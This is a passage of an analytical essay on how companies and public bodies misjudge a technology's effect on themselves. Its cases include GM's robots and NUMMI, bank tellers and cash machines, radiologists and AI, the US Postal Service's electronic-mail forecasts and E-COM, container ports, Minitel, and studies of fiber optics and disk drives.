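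Chip-making roadmaps support the same reply. If nobody could have known the dates, the forecasts should have been too early about as often as they were too late, but Kapoor describes forecasts that were mostly too early, often by a factor of two. A company that had noticed this could have taken the outside view without any special insight into the technology, by doubling the official figure and allowing for the chance that the technology would never arrive.

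Another reply is that some companies did better than others in the same industry with the same technology, which suggests that the effect could have been known. Vecchiato (2016), in *Disruptive innovation, managerial cognition, and technology competition outcomes*, compares the phone makers Motorola and Nokia in the 1990s. Motorola's managers thought people wanted mobile phones to work more efficiently. In its 1994 letter to stockholders, the company wrote that customers wanted "tools for improving productivity", and it made small, light phones for business people. Nokia's managers thought people wanted phones to keep up their social lives, and Nokia overtook Motorola.

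The comparison is weaker than it looks, because Vecchiato picked pairs of companies that had made opposite choices and then fared differently. If ten phone makers hold ten different beliefs about customers, one is likely to be right by luck. Nokia's managers later misjudged what would matter in smartphones, so their success in the 1990s does not show that they were good at forecasting in general.

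Research on drug companies by Kapoor and Thomas Klueter may be more telling. According to the Mack Institute, they found that companies often foresaw a threatening technology but still failed to work out how to sell products based on it. Those that succeeded tended to have brought in outsiders through alliances, acquisitions or new units. Since the others had also foreseen the threat, a lack of warning cannot explain their failure. The outsiders may have known more about the new business, or they may have had less to lose from the decline of the old one.

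### How to tell "unknowable" from "not looked for"

Historians could test this view by collecting every dated forecast that companies in one industry made about themselves, including the companies that prospered. If the local effect was unknowable, the forecasts should fall on both sides of what happened. If most of them missed in the same direction, the companies probably shared a belief or an incentive, and someone could have corrected for it. The collection has to be complete, or at least a random sample, because historians study the archives of bankrupt companies more than those of successful, uneventful ones.

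A company's records can show whether it tried to find out how a trend would affect it. If Polaroid had paid for a careful survey in 1990 on whether camcorder owners missed having prints, and the answers had been encouraging, its belief in prints would look like a reasonable bet that failed. If nobody commissioned such a study while the company spent $600 million on a medical printing system, Polaroid did not try to find out. Camcorder sales were public at the time, and asking their owners would have cost very little.

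Outsiders' forecasts are useful too, if the record of them is complete. Alex Henderson, an analyst with no film business to defend, said in 1991 that customers might want discs and not prints. But many analysts wrote about photography, and one correct remark among hundreds of guesses proves little. We would need all the forecasts, including the wrong ones, to tell whether people without a stake in film saw the danger more clearly than people with one.

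The best evidence would come from forecasts made now. Kapoor complains that nobody tracks big technology forecasts, and he planned to build models for the car industry and check their accuracy. A company could do the same for its own sales and margins by writing down probabilities. If it gives a 20 percent chance to each of 50 unwelcome events and 25 happen, its managers are too optimistic about the company. If about ten happen, its probabilities are accurate, even though it could not say which ten events to expect.

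## Do organizations also overestimate the effect on themselves?

Organizations sometimes expect a technology to change them much more than it does. General Motors, for example, spent about $45 billion in the 1980s, largely on robots and other factory technology, to catch up with its Japanese rivals, but by 1986 it had the highest costs in the industry.

Overestimates help to separate the rival explanations. If leaders misjudge a technology mainly because they are protecting the old business, they should usually underestimate its effect. Automation is a good place to look for overestimates, because people have predicted for decades that machines would replace the workers in factories, banks and hospitals, and there are figures on what happened to those workers.

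### General Motors and its robots

In 1980 GM lost $763 million, only the second annual loss in its history. That year Roger Smith, who became chairman in 1981, said that "automation came along just in time to save us", according to Tuck School of Business' *GM and the Great Automation Solution*. Armstrong and Shah's *A Smarter Strategy for Using Robots* says that Smith came back from visiting a Toyota factory convinced that GM had to automate. In 1982 the company announced a "factory of the future" in Saginaw, Michigan, where 4,000 robots would run production and cut up to two years from GM's five-year production cycle.

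Smith was right that robots would spread through car factories. In *The International Assembly Plant Study*, MacDuffie and Pil describe the welding and painting departments of the early 1990s as highly automated, although final assembly still took a lot of labor. GM's spending on new technology rose from $6 billion in 1983 to $10 billion in 1985.

The new plants did not work as planned. GM spent $500 million on a factory at Hamtramck in Detroit, which opened in 1985 with 260 robots and 50 driverless vehicles, according to the University of Texas' *GM's Plants*, part of a 1997 course project based on press reports. The same project's *Results* describes robots that smashed cars, dismembered each other, fitted the wrong parts and sprayed paint everywhere. The driverless vehicles often broke down. The computers monitoring the line produced more data than workers could read in time to adjust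 the robots.

In 1986 GM made 11.7 cars per employee, while Ford made 16.1 and Toyota 57.7. The comparison with Toyota exaggerates the gap, because GM made more than two-thirds of its own parts and its figure includes the workers who made them. But by 1985 GM's own reports had shown that four years of heavy spending had not reduced Japanese carmakers' cost advantage. Robert Lutz, who was a senior executive at all three big American carmakers, blamed GM's accounting. He said it counted every cut in assembly labor as a cut in costs but left out the price of the machines and the cost of the more expensive technicians who maintained them.

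Some people at GM did object, including F. Alan Smith, the finance chief. He pointed out in 1986 that the $34.7 billion GM planned to spend by 1989 could have bought both Toyota and Nissan. Buying them would have nearly doubled GM's share of the world market, and he asked whether the company could expect its spending program to double it. The board had kept approving Roger Smith's plans, and one retired director said that "unanimity on this board is assumed".

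GM meets the three-part test for a local misjudgment if it forecast that robots would spread. If it forecast that car factories would soon run almost without people, it was also wrong about the trend.

GM's decline had causes besides its robots. Its share of the American market fell from 46 percent in 1980 to 20 percent in 2009, the year it went bankrupt. Helper and Henderson (2014), in *Management Practices, Relational Contracts, and the Decline of General Motors*, attribute this partly to a failure to understand the competition. Market share is therefore a poor measure of the robots' effect, and the hours it took to build a car are a better one.

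### NUMMI and the plant studies

GM had a different way of making cars inside its own company. In 1982 it had closed its assembly plant in Fremont, California, which had some of the worst productivity and quality in GM. In 1984 GM and Toyota reopened the plant as a joint venture, New United Motor Manufacturing, Inc. (NUMMI). Toyota designed the cars and ran the plant, and GM sold the main models.

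Adler's *The 'Learning Bureaucracy'* (1992), based on interviews with managers, workers and union officials, reports that 85 percent of the people NUMMI hired had worked at the old plant. The same union represented them. Within two years NUMMI was the most productive car assembly plant in the United States. Absenteeism averaged 2.5 percent, compared with about 25 percent at the old plant.

Toyota did this without turning NUMMI into a high-tech factory like Hamtramck, according to the University of Texas's *Failure Reasons*. It grouped workers into teams with simpler job classifications and gave them more power to stop the line when they saw a problem. The old plant had employed 82 industrial engineers to define how people should do their jobs. NUMMI had none, because the teams wrote and revised their own instructions, which everyone then had to follow to the second.

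NUMMI also had advantages unrelated to teams. It built a renamed Toyota Corolla, which may have been easier to assemble than GM's own designs. Its workers had seen the plant close two years earlier, so they presumably had strong reasons to make the new one succeed. A single plant cannot show how much each factor contributed, but researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology soon had many more to study.

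In 1986 John Krafcik compared NUMMI with the old Fremont plant, another GM plant and the Toyota plant on which NUMMI was modeled. By 1990 he and John Paul MacDuffie had survey data from 70 plants around the world. They measured the hours of work needed to build a car. To make plants comparable, they counted only tasks that nearly every plant performs, which left out stamping body panels and making seats. They also adjusted for the size of the car and its optional equipment, and ignored the hours of absent workers.

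MacDuffie and Krafcik (1992), in *Integrating Technology and Human Resources for High-Performance Manufacturing*, grouped the plants by how they organized work and how many production steps machines performed. Mass-production plants kept large stocks of parts and gave workers narrow jobs. Lean plants kept small stocks, so problems showed up quickly, and trained workers to solve them. The table shows the average hours per car and defects per 100 cars.

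| | Mass production | Lean production |
|---|---|---|
| Less automated | 41 hours, 104 defects | 35 hours, 73 defects |
| More automated | 30 hours, 79 defects | 22 hours, 49 defects |

More automated plants needed fewer hours per car than less automated ones, 27 percent fewer among mass-production plants and 37 percent fewer among lean plants. Highly automated mass-production plants even needed less labor than lean plants with little automation, though there were very few of those lean plants. So GM was right that robots could save labor, and the popular lesson that good management beats machinery is too simple. But GM overestimated the savings. It expected robots to close the gap with Toyota, but highly automated mass-production plants still needed 36 percent more hours per car than highly automated lean plants.

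These are comparisons between plants at one time, so they can't prove that lean methods made the robots more useful. Better managers may have chosen both. Part of the saving is also true by definition, since a step a machine performs takes no assembly worker's time.

Hours per car also leave out the cost of the machines. Suppose robots costing $250 million save 11 hours on each car, an hour of labor costs $25, and the plant makes 200,000 cars a year. The robots save $55 million a year and pay for themselves in about four and a half years. If the plant runs at half capacity, as some of GM's did because of computer faults, they take about nine years. So GM could have been right about the hours each car would need and still have lost money.

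### Flexible machines used rigidly

American manufacturers outside the car industry also used only part of what their automated machines could do. In "Postindustrial Manufacturing" (Harvard Business Review, 1986), Ramchandran Jaikumar compared 35 flexible manufacturing systems in the United States with 60 in Japan. Such a system is a group of computer-controlled machine tools that can switch from one part to another without lengthy resetting. The average American system made 10 different parts, and the average Japanese system made 93.

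The American companies had bought machines that could make many different parts, but they used them much as they had used the old ones, to make a few parts in large numbers. Citing Jaikumar, MacDuffie and Krafcik argue that mass producers tend to run general-purpose equipment as if it were built for one product. A company's routines can therefore reduce the effect of a technology it has bought, and a buyer who forecasts from the machine's specifications will expect too much.

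*An Empirical Study of Manufacturing Flexibility in Printed-Circuit Board Assembly* (Suarez, Cusumano and Fine, 1992) similarly found that, among 31 plants in Europe, Japan and the United States, those with more automation were less flexible. Plants that involved workers in solving problems, worked closely with suppliers and had flexible pay were more flexible. As with the car plants, this is a correlation, and some plants may have automated heavily because they made few products to begin with.

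Researchers sometimes overestimated the trend too. *An International Comparison of Flexible Manufacturing Systems Technology*, a 1987 survey of 253 factories, found that the number of these systems was growing exponentially in most regions and concluded that the factory of the future would soon be widespread. This extrapolated how many systems companies would buy, but the American companies in Jaikumar's sample already owned theirs and were producing little variety with them.

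### Cash machines and bank tellers

Banks began installing cash machines in the 1970s. The machines dispensed cash and took deposits, two of a teller's most common tasks, and people imagined they would replace both tellers and bank branches, according to Brookings' *Not all robots take your job, some become your co-worker*. For about three decades, the machines didn't replace either.

Bessen (2015) explains why in *Toil and Technology*. Between 1988 and 2004 the average urban branch went from 20 tellers to 13. That made a branch cheaper to run, so banks opened more of them to compete for customers, and the number of urban branches rose by 43 percent. Tellers also spent less time counting cash and more time selling loans and other services, which made each teller more valuable to the bank.

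If each branch needs 13 tellers instead of 20, a bank needs 54 percent more branches to employ the same number. With only 43 percent more, it would have 7 percent fewer tellers. Bessen's national figures show no fall, so tellers elsewhere or other changes must have made up the difference. The growth in branches probably had other causes as well, since American law made it easier for banks to expand across state lines in the 1990s.

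Teller jobs did fall later. The United States had about 600,000 tellers in the late 2000s and 339,200 in 2025. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Tellers* projects a further 13 percent decline by 2035, to 294,500. The bureau gives two main reasons. Customers who deposit checks by phone rarely visit a branch, so banks are closing branches. Video kiosks and more capable cash machines will also let each remaining branch operate with fewer tellers.

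The cash machine took over a task inside the branch, but the phone removed the need to go there. Someone who predicted in 1975 that technology would eventually cut the number of tellers was right, but would have been wrong about both the timing and the technology if they had expected the cash machine to do it within a few years. The opposite mistake was just as easy to make. By 2015 the teller had become a standard example of a job that survives automation, and anyone who took Bessen's chart as a forecast for tellers would have been badly wrong about the next ten years.

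The three-part test does not apply to these forecasts because they are about an occupation. But a bank planning its staff had to make the same calculation. If it had counted the tasks a cash machine could do and cut its tellers to match, it would have had too few people to sell loans while its rivals were opening branches.

### Automating a task and removing a job

When a machine takes over part of a job, workers spend less time on each customer, so the service needs fewer workers for the same number of customers. But the service also becomes cheaper or faster, which can bring in more customers. If the machine takes over a share *s* of the work, demand has to grow by a factor of 1/(1 − *s*) to keep everyone employed, which means it must double if the machine does half the work.

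That can happen even when machines do nearly all the work. Bessen gives the example of power looms, which automated 98 percent of the labor needed to weave a yard of cloth in the 19th century. People would have had to buy about 50 times as much cloth to keep the same amount of weaving work, yet the number of factory weaving jobs rose. That count leaves out hand weavers, many of whom the looms ruined. But once people have all the cloth or bank branches they want, further automation cuts jobs.

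The remaining work changes too. As machines took over routine weaving, factories paid more for weavers who could coordinate several looms. At GM, the remaining work included repairing robots and reading their data, which the company had not planned for.

A forecast that counts only the tasks a machine can perform leaves out all of this. In 2013 Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne estimated that 47 percent of American employment was in occupations at high risk of automation within a decade or so. Bessen objected that an occupation can lose many of its tasks and still keep its workers. The same caution applies to companies such as Snap and Block, which have cited AI as a reason for layoffs.

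### Radiology

In 2016 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, whose research helped to create modern AI, told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists, the doctors who specialize in interpreting medical images. He said it was "completely obvious" that AI would do better than radiologists within five years, adding that "it might be 10 years", according to The New Republic.

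*A decade after the 'Godfather of AI' said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that ten years later the United States has about 10 percent more radiologists. Their average salary was $571,000 in 2025, and a recruiting site counted 7,469 open jobs in May 2026. *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists* (Jones, November 2026) describes a shortage of 600 imaging technologists in the San Francisco area. This shortage suggests strong demand for scans, but technologists operate the scanners, and Hinton's advice was about the doctors who read the images.

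Roughly half of radiologists in the United States use AI in some way, according to AuntMinnie's *Replacing radiologists doesn't remove risk*. But a study of three hospitals, cited in Works in Progress' *AI isn't replacing radiologists* (2025), found that radiologists spent only 36 percent of their time interpreting images. They spent much of the rest supervising scans, advising other doctors and teaching. A reader objected under the Works in Progress article that the study's total included meals and hands-on procedures, so the share is probably higher for a radiologist who mainly reads scans.

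If reading scans takes 36 percent of radiologists' time and AI did all of it, the number of scans would have to rise by 56 percent to keep every radiologist busy. Radiologists' caseloads rose by 25 percent between 2018 and early 2025, which would leave work for about 80 percent of them. So radiologists kept their jobs partly because demand grew and partly because hospitals still had them read the images. Medicare and Medicaid, the government health programs, pay only if a licensed physician makes the final reading, and many insurers won't cover diagnoses that software makes alone. If those rules changed, the number of radiologists could fall quickly, as the number of bank tellers did after phones replaced branch visits.

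People can also change how they work when a machine helps them. In the late 1990s and 2000s, American clinics adopted software that marked suspicious spots on breast X-rays, after trials suggested it would help doctors find more cancers. In a study of 43 clinics, the seven that used it performed 20 percent more biopsies but found no more cancer. In a separate experiment, doctors using the software's prompts found barely half of the cancers, while doctors without them found 68 percent. Many doctors seemed to take a missing mark as a sign that nothing was wrong. The software was far cruder than today's AI, but hospitals that relied on the trials overestimated what it would do for them.

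Hinton was an outsider to the profession, so his forecast doesn't show that radiologists misjudged themselves. The economist Joshua Gans, who was in the room, distinguishes Hinton's prediction, which was about a task, from his advice, which was about a career. Hinton said in 2025 that he had meant only image analysis. The physician who wrote the New Republic article knows people who chose other careers because of such predictions. Those people made a local forecast by treating the task as the whole job.

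### What is left of the three explanations

The simplest version of the profit explanation, that leaders play down whatever threatens the old business, does not account for GM, which overestimated robots and spent far too much on them. GM expected robots to make the same cars more cheaply without cannibalizing its sales, so Smith could protect the old business by believing in them. An incentive to protect the old business should therefore make forecasts too comfortable, which can mean overestimating a technology as well as underestimating it. Polaroid's belief in prints was comfortable in the same way.

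The part of that explanation about routines fits the evidence better. Like the newspapers Clark Gilbert studied, GM found money quickly when it felt threatened and then spent it in the old way. It bought robots but kept the narrow jobs and accounting rules of mass production. The American companies Jaikumar studied did much the same with flexible machines.

GM also supports the view that managers' beliefs distort the local forecast. Smith visited a Toyota factory and concluded that GM needed more machinery, although the former Ford president Phil Benton later pointed out that Toyota was less automated than Nissan and more successful. Smith kept this belief even while GM's own former workers at NUMMI were outperforming its newest plants. But he had approved NUMMI partly to learn from Toyota, so he must have suspected that GM was missing something besides robots.

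The third view, that nobody could have known, fits the bank tellers best. A banker in the 1970s could not have foreseen changes in branching law, let alone phones that could photograph a check. The view fits GM only for the first few years. In 1982 no large carmaker had tried to run a plant with thousands of robots, so Smith had little evidence to judge by. By the end of 1986 he had GM's own cost reports, his finance chief's objection and NUMMI's results. GM had spent $25 billion on new technology in the previous three years and was planning to spend another $34.7 billion.

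None of these organizations exaggerated a danger to itself, which is the error hardest to explain as wishful thinking. Kodak came closest when it bought a drug company, but its fear about digital cameras proved justified. Some companies probably do prepare for disasters that never arrive, but they rarely become famous cases.

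## Do governments and public bodies make the same error?

Public bodies have no shareholders and often no rivals, so the pressures that led Blockbuster to stop promoting its online service should affect them less. If they still misjudge what a technology will do to them, profit cannot be the whole explanation. The US Postal Service provides the best evidence, because several official bodies forecast in writing how electronic mail would affect it, and it publishes its mail volume every year.

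### Forecasting the decline of the letter

In 1976 Benjamin Bailar, then head of the Postal Service, predicted that electronic payments would reduce First-Class mail, its profitable business in letters, bills and checks (McAllister, *Former PMG Benjamin Bailar, in 1976 speech, predicted troubles ahead for USPS*). Congress set up a Commission on Postal Service the same year. In April 1977 the commission called the loss of mail to electronic systems "a major threat to the basic business of the Postal Service" and warned that by the time anyone could measure the loss, it would be too late to act. *Implications of Electronic Mail for the Postal Service's Work Force* (1981), a report by GAO, Congress's auditors, quotes the warning.

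The Commission had reason to worry because bills, checks and other financial papers made up 70 to 80 percent of First-Class mail, according to *The Premature Death of Electronic Mail* (Ellis, 2013). William Anderson, a GAO official, told Congress in April 1978 that the Commission expected 56 billion pieces of First-Class mail in 1985, 23 percent fewer than there would be without electronic systems. Other studies put the loss as high as 50 percent.

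If 56 billion pieces was 77 percent of the total, the Commission must have expected about 73 billion without electronic payments. USPS's *First-Class Mail Since 1926* (2026) reports that the Postal Service carried 72.4 billion in 1985, very close to that figure. Electronic payments may have replaced some letters while faster growth made up for the loss, but the Postal Service's mail volume did not fall.

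In 1982 the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which advised Congress on technology, studied the same question with computer models. It warned that the results depended heavily on its assumptions. It mostly assumed that mail would otherwise grow by 2 or 3 percent a year, and concluded that mail volume would probably peak within ten years and then fall. The table compares the forecasts with the official counts, including the totals in USPS's *Pieces of Mail Since 1789*.

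| Forecast | Made in | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 56 billion First-Class pieces in 1985 | 1977 | 72.4 billion in 1985; volume fell back below 56 billion in 2019 |
| All mail peaks by about 1992 | 1982 | It peaked in 2006, at 213.1 billion pieces |
| All mail falls below its 1981 level of 110.1 billion in the 1990s | 1982 | It did so in 2025 |
| 70 to 110 billion pieces of mail in 2000 | 1982 | 207.9 billion |

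The OTA went wrong partly because its models underestimated growth in mail volume, which rose by about 3.4 percent a year between 1981 and 2000 even though fax machines, email and electronic payments were replacing some mail. Mail other than First-Class, most of it advertising, more than doubled. Computers probably helped by making it cheap to print and address bills and advertisements in bulk, so for about two decades they may have increased mail volume, although forecasters had expected them to reduce it.

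The forecasters were right about the long-run direction. FedTech's *The Postal Service's 30-Year Relationship with Email* (2013) concludes that the OTA's prediction was right but its timeline was wrong. NALC's *E-COM*, an article in the letter carriers' union magazine, judges the 1977 forecast about two decades early. That is roughly right for the start of the decline, since First-Class mail peaked in 2001, but it understates the error in the Commission's actual number, which was reached 34 years later than expected. The forecasters were also right about how the decline would happen. Businesses have increasingly switched to electronic billing and payment, according to the Postal Service's inspector general (USPS OIG), and advertisers have moved online.

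Once the decline had begun, forecasters made the opposite error and underestimated it. Around 2010, consultants advising the Postal Service forecast that it would carry about 150 billion pieces of mail in 2020. It carried 129 billion, and volume had already fallen below 143 billion in 2019, before the pandemic.

### Electronic mail on paper

The Postal Service's plan assumed that electronic messages would still end up on paper. In September 1978 it asked its regulator, the Postal Rate Commission, to approve Electronic Computer Originated Mail, or E-COM. A business would send a batch of bills or notices from its computer, and the Postal Service would transmit them to post offices near the recipients. Staff there would print them and put them in envelopes, and letter carriers would deliver them within two days.

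According to GAO, the Postal Service planned to follow E-COM with a much larger Electronic Message Service System, which would accept both paper letters, which it would scan, and computer files, and print them near their destination. It expected the system to handle about 25 billion pieces a year from 87 sites by the mid-1990s and to cost about $1.8 billion in 1978 dollars.

E-COM opened in January 1982, 40 months after the proposal. It carried 3.2 million messages in its first year and 23 million in fiscal 1984, according to USPS's *E-COM, Electronic Computer Originated Mail*. The 1984 volume was about one message for every 3,000 pieces of First-Class mail. The Cato Institute, a think tank that favors free markets, estimated in 1985 that the Postal Service lost $5.25 on each message, according to FedTech. The Postal Service closed E-COM in September 1985 after failing to find a buyer.

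Ellis blames politics. Telecommunications companies feared that the Postal Service would use its income from letters to undercut them, and later claim a monopoly over messages between computers. One of them, Graphnet, appealed to the Federal Communications Commission, which asserted authority over the whole service, including delivery of the printed letters. The Rate Commission redesigned E-COM to avoid a fight over jurisdiction. It barred the Postal Service from transmitting messages between post offices, so customers had to arrange that separately with a telecommunications company. It also forbade the Postal Service to support E-COM with income from other mail. In 1984 the Postal Service asked to raise the price of a one-page message from 26 cents to 31. The Rate Commission recommended 52, and the Postal Service's governors gave up.

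This is good evidence that the Postal Service was not complacent and that E-COM never had a fair trial, but much weaker evidence that a fair trial would have saved E-COM. The OTA expected messages that stayed on screens to overtake printed ones well before 2000, and reported that private companies were putting most of their research into on-screen messages. Ellis concedes that even the original design had flaws.

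The Postal Service meets the three-part test for a local misjudgment. It foresaw the spread of electronic messages, but its plan for 25 billion printed messages contained a channel error like Polaroid's, because it expected to earn money by turning electronic messages back into paper. Its managers had an interest in believing this, since only printed messages needed letter carriers. At a conference in December 1980, a senior postal official said "We must control service", according to FedSmith's *Mail Chauvinism* (2002), which retells a 1981 magazine article.

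But organizations with no letter carriers to protect shared the belief. The telecommunications companies that opposed E-COM invested hundreds of millions of dollars in similar services. RCA, an electronics company with its own equipment to sell, forecast a market of 25 billion printed messages a year. The OTA thought that was too high, but still advised planning for between 7 and 17 billion within 20 years. Self-interest does not easily explain the OTA's mistake, since it had nothing to sell and no workforce to keep busy.

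### Old docks in New York and London

Cranes can move a shipping container between ships, trucks and trains without anyone unpacking it. Container ships need large open yards beside the water, which crowded city docks did not have. *The Box*, Marc Levinson's history of the container, describes how New York City kept rebuilding its old piers while cargo moved across the harbor to New Jersey.

In the late 1940s the Port Authority, an agency owned jointly by the states of New York and New Jersey, offered to take over New York City's piers and spend more than $100 million on them. The city refused and rebuilt them itself. In December 1955 the Port Authority announced plans to turn a marsh at Elizabeth, New Jersey, into a new port. The first modern container ship sailed from neighboring Newark the following April. The city kept building piers for ordinary cargo, including Pier 40 in Manhattan,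 which opened in the early 1960s for the Holland America Line. Manhattan's dockworkers had about 1.4 million days of work in 1963–64 and about 127,000 in 1975–76.

The city's building program implied a local forecast that turned out to be wrong. It is less clear whether the city ever expected containers to replace ordinary cargo. If it did not, it missed the trend itself, and its case is more like the story usually told about Ken Olsen and the personal computer than like Kodak's.

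The Port Authority and the city could watch the same ships, but the Port Authority could build on either side of the harbor, while the city could build only inside its own limits, where the dockworkers lived and voted. A terminal in New Jersey would keep cargo in the harbor but not jobs in Manhattan, so city officials who understood containers perfectly might still have rebuilt the piers. The Port Authority did not necessarily forecast better, since it chose Elizabeth before anyone knew whether container ships would be profitable.

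The Port of London Authority, a public body, did act on the trend. In the 1960s it built container berths at Tilbury, about 25 miles down the Thames from the old docks. The dockers' union refused to handle most containers there from early 1968 until 1970, and much of the traffic went to Felixstowe, a small, privately owned port on the east coast. The old docks upriver closed one after another between 1967 and 1981. Fred Olsen, a private Norwegian shipping line, also misjudged the old docks. It opened a modern terminal there, at Millwall, around 1970, and Millwall closed ten years later.

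The Port of London Authority was right about the technology and had chosen a suitable place for it, but it misjudged its own workforce, whose agreement to the change it needed. This local misjudgment about timing was different from New York's.

### Minitel

In January 1978 two French officials, Simon Nora and Alain Minc, presented President Valéry Giscard d'Estaing with a report on the computerization of society. They foresaw that computers and telephone lines would merge into networks as ordinary as the electricity supply, and coined the word *télématique* for this merger. They feared that American companies, especially IBM, would control these networks, and wanted the French state to build up its own.

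In February 1981 GAO noted that France was trying to replace phone books with electronic directories. The state telephone administration gave subscribers a small terminal, the Minitel, for free. From 1984 people could also use it to reach private services such as banking, train bookings and chat lines, and pay for them through their phone bill. France had roughly nine million terminals by the late 1990s. The network closed in June 2012.

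Minitel lasted thirty years and brought online services into French homes a decade before the web did, so the original plan was not a misjudgment. The error came when the internet arrived. In 1994 Gérard Théry, who had run the telephone administration when it began the Minitel project, wrote a report for the prime minister on "information superhighways". He foresaw fast fiber-optic networks reaching every home, but he thought the internet was poorly suited to commercial services. Three years later Prime Minister Lionel Jospin warned that Minitel, a purely national network, could hold back new uses of information technology.

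Théry correctly predicted that households would go online for shopping and entertainment but misjudged which network they would use, which is a channel error. His report meets the test only loosely because it was advice to the government rather than the telephone company's own plan. The damage is also uncertain, since French households took up broadband quickly in the 2000s.

Minitel is the weakest evidence that public bodies make this error without a profit motive. The state telephone company kept a share of users' per-minute charges, so the replacement effect would have discouraged it from moving them quickly to the internet, much as it would a private monopolist.

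### What takes the place of profit

A public body may not need a profit, but it needs income, and the old service usually provides it. In 1980 a First-Class letter brought the Postal Service about 20 cents and added about 13 cents to its costs. The remaining 7 cents, on 60 billion letters, came to $4.2 billion. That paid about 55 percent of the fixed costs, such as keeping post offices open and sending carriers along every route. Losing 10 billion letters would have left a gap of $700 million. To fill it from First-Class mail alone, the Postal Service would have had to charge 1.4 cents more for each of the other 50 billion letters, a rise of 7 percent. The higher price could have driven away more letters.

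Something similar is happening now. First-Class Mail volume fell 5.1 percent in fiscal 2026 while revenue from it rose 1.2 percent, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Postal Service reports $6.5 billion loss for fiscal 2026* (2026), so the average piece brought in almost 7 percent more than the year before.

Legal duties prevent the Postal Service from shrinking in step with its falling income. A 1970 law obliges it to serve all communities, including places where a post office cannot pay for itself. Fortune's *What the Postal Service can't deliver* pointed out in 1973 that a private corporation could have closed many routes and post offices and perhaps stopped working at weekends. The Postal Service carried about 1 percent less mail in 2025 than in 1981, but it now delivers to 170 million addresses, roughly twice as many as in 1980. Each address therefore gets about half as much mail, and a delivery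 network, like Kodak's film factories, is expensive to run at half its old load. Over the same period the Postal Service closed only about 14 percent of its post offices. Sanders (2026), in *USPS warns of major changes to post offices and mail delivery*, reports that 70 percent of routes and about 58 percent of post offices lose money.

Jobs and voters also affect what public bodies do. Wages and benefits made up about 85 percent of the Postal Service's costs around 1980, so large savings meant cutting jobs in every congressional district. Congress seriously considered reducing delivery from six days a week to five in its 1981 budget but did not approve the change, and carriers still deliver six days a week.

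Duties and jobs don't necessarily distort a forecast. A postal manager in 1980 could have foreseen the next 45 years exactly and still have had to keep the routes. The Postal Service also needed political permission for new ventures. Its deputy head told a Senate subcommittee in 1979 that it would not "spend any huge sums of money" on electronic communications without some sign of approval from the president and Congress. A private company with the same forecast could have gone ahead, though it would have had to persuade its investors, as Blockbuster's chief executive found.

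Public bodies also have a reason to exaggerate threats more often than companies do. A company that predicts its own decline frightens its shareholders, but a public body that does so may receive money or new powers. The warnings of the 1970s supported the Postal Service's request to enter the electronic mail business. In 2026 Postmaster General David Steiner warned that deliveries might stop in 2027 for lack of money. After a temporary price rise and other emergency measures, the Postal Service seems able to keep going until at least 2031, according to Sanders. Steiner may still have been right to warn, because without his warning some of those measures might not have happened.

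Postal leaders sometimes rejected gloomy forecasts, however. In 1980 the postmaster general told GAO that its projections of mail volume and staffing were "guesstimates" that should be used with great caution. GAO had suggested that electronic mail could greatly reduce the workforce by 2000. The workforce was larger in 2000 than in 1980, so he was right to doubt the projections, whatever his motives.

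The view that profits and routines hold organizations back is therefore right only if it also includes budgets, jobs, legal duties and fixed territory, which affect public bodies the way profit affects a company. New York's harbor supports this wider view, because two public bodies with different territories invested very differently there.

The Postal Service's record gives more support to the other two views, each on a different question. Forecasts of mail volume were too low before the decline and too high after it began, although the Commission and the OTA had no mail business of their own. We would expect errors in both directions if nobody could have known the timing of the decline. The forecasts of printed electronic mail were all too high, by billions of pieces, which suggests a shared belief that people would want their messages on paper.

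## What predicts the error across many organizations

A single case such as Polaroid's cannot show which traits make an organization likely to misjudge itself, because any two organizations differ in many ways. Some researchers have therefore compared many companies that faced the same new technology. Nearly all of these researchers measured how quickly the companies responded or whether they survived, rather than what the companies expected to happen. Their findings are the best available evidence on what predicts local misjudgment, but this evidence is indirect.

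### What leaders wrote and said

Researchers can estimate what a chief executive is thinking about by counting words in the company's annual letter to shareholders. Kaplan (2008), in *Cognition, capabilities, and incentives*, used this measure for 71 communications companies during the spread of fiber optics, which carries data as light. She compared it, along with the companies' technical capabilities and incentives, with how much each company later invested in optical technologies. Each of the three mattered separately, and the companies changed most when all three favored the new technology. A chief executive's attention could make up for weakness in the other two.

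*Cognition and Renewal* (Eggers and Kaplan, 2009) examined when companies entered the fiber-optics market, using a hazard model, which estimates the chance that a company not yet in the market will enter in the next period. Companies entered sooner when their chief executives paid attention to the new technology and more slowly when they paid attention to existing technologies. Kaplan, Murray and Henderson (2003) studied 15 large drug companies over 23 years and found more tentative evidence that senior managers' recognition of biotechnology predicted what their companies did about it.

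Attention to a new technology may matter less if leaders are also preoccupied with the old one. *Looking out of the window & into the mirror* (Eklund, Raj and Eggers, 2022) used conference call transcripts to study 70 American electric utilities from 2003 to 2019. The utilities had always sold power from large, distant plants, but rooftop solar panels and batteries now let customers produce and store their own. Talk about this new business was less likely to lead a utility to adopt it if its leaders also talked a lot about the old business, or if the company had a complex structure. Such talk was more likely to lead to adoption if leaders also talked about changing the organization itself. The link between talk about the new business and giving up the old one was less clear.

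These studies share two weaknesses. A chief executive who has already approved a fiber-optics project will naturally write about it, so the words may follow from the decision instead of causing it. Measuring investment after the letter, as Kaplan did, only partly solves this, because companies plan investments well ahead. Word counts also measure attention to a topic, not opinions about it. A letter warning that fiber optics will ruin the company could receive the same score as one promising that it will make shareholders rich, despite their opposite local forecasts.

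### Disk drives and the fear of competing with oneself

Mitsuru Igami, an economist at Yale, estimated how much cannibalization slowed established makers of hard disk drives and how much the wish to pre-empt rivals sped them up. His estimates appeared in a working paper, *Estimating the Innovator's Dilemma* (Igami, 2013), and in a version published in 2017. Over several generations of drives, only about half of the established makers adopted the next size, and those that did were about two years behind the newcomers.

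Igami studied the switch from 5.25-inch to 3.5-inch drives in desktop computers between 1981 and 1998. He first estimated how readily buyers would substitute one size for the other and what each cost to make. He then built a model in which every established maker decides each year whether to carry on, adopt the new size or leave the business, and looked for the adoption costs that best explained what the companies did. Finally, he removed one motive at a time and ran the model again.

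In the working paper, the share of newcomers that had adopted the small drive averaged 10.3 percentage points higher than the share of established makers. To remove cannibalization, Igami modeled each established maker as two independent companies, one selling old drives and the other free to launch new ones. This shrank the gap to 5.3 points. Removing the incentive to pre-empt rivals widened it to 16.5 points. The published version attributes at least 57 percent of the gap to cannibalization.

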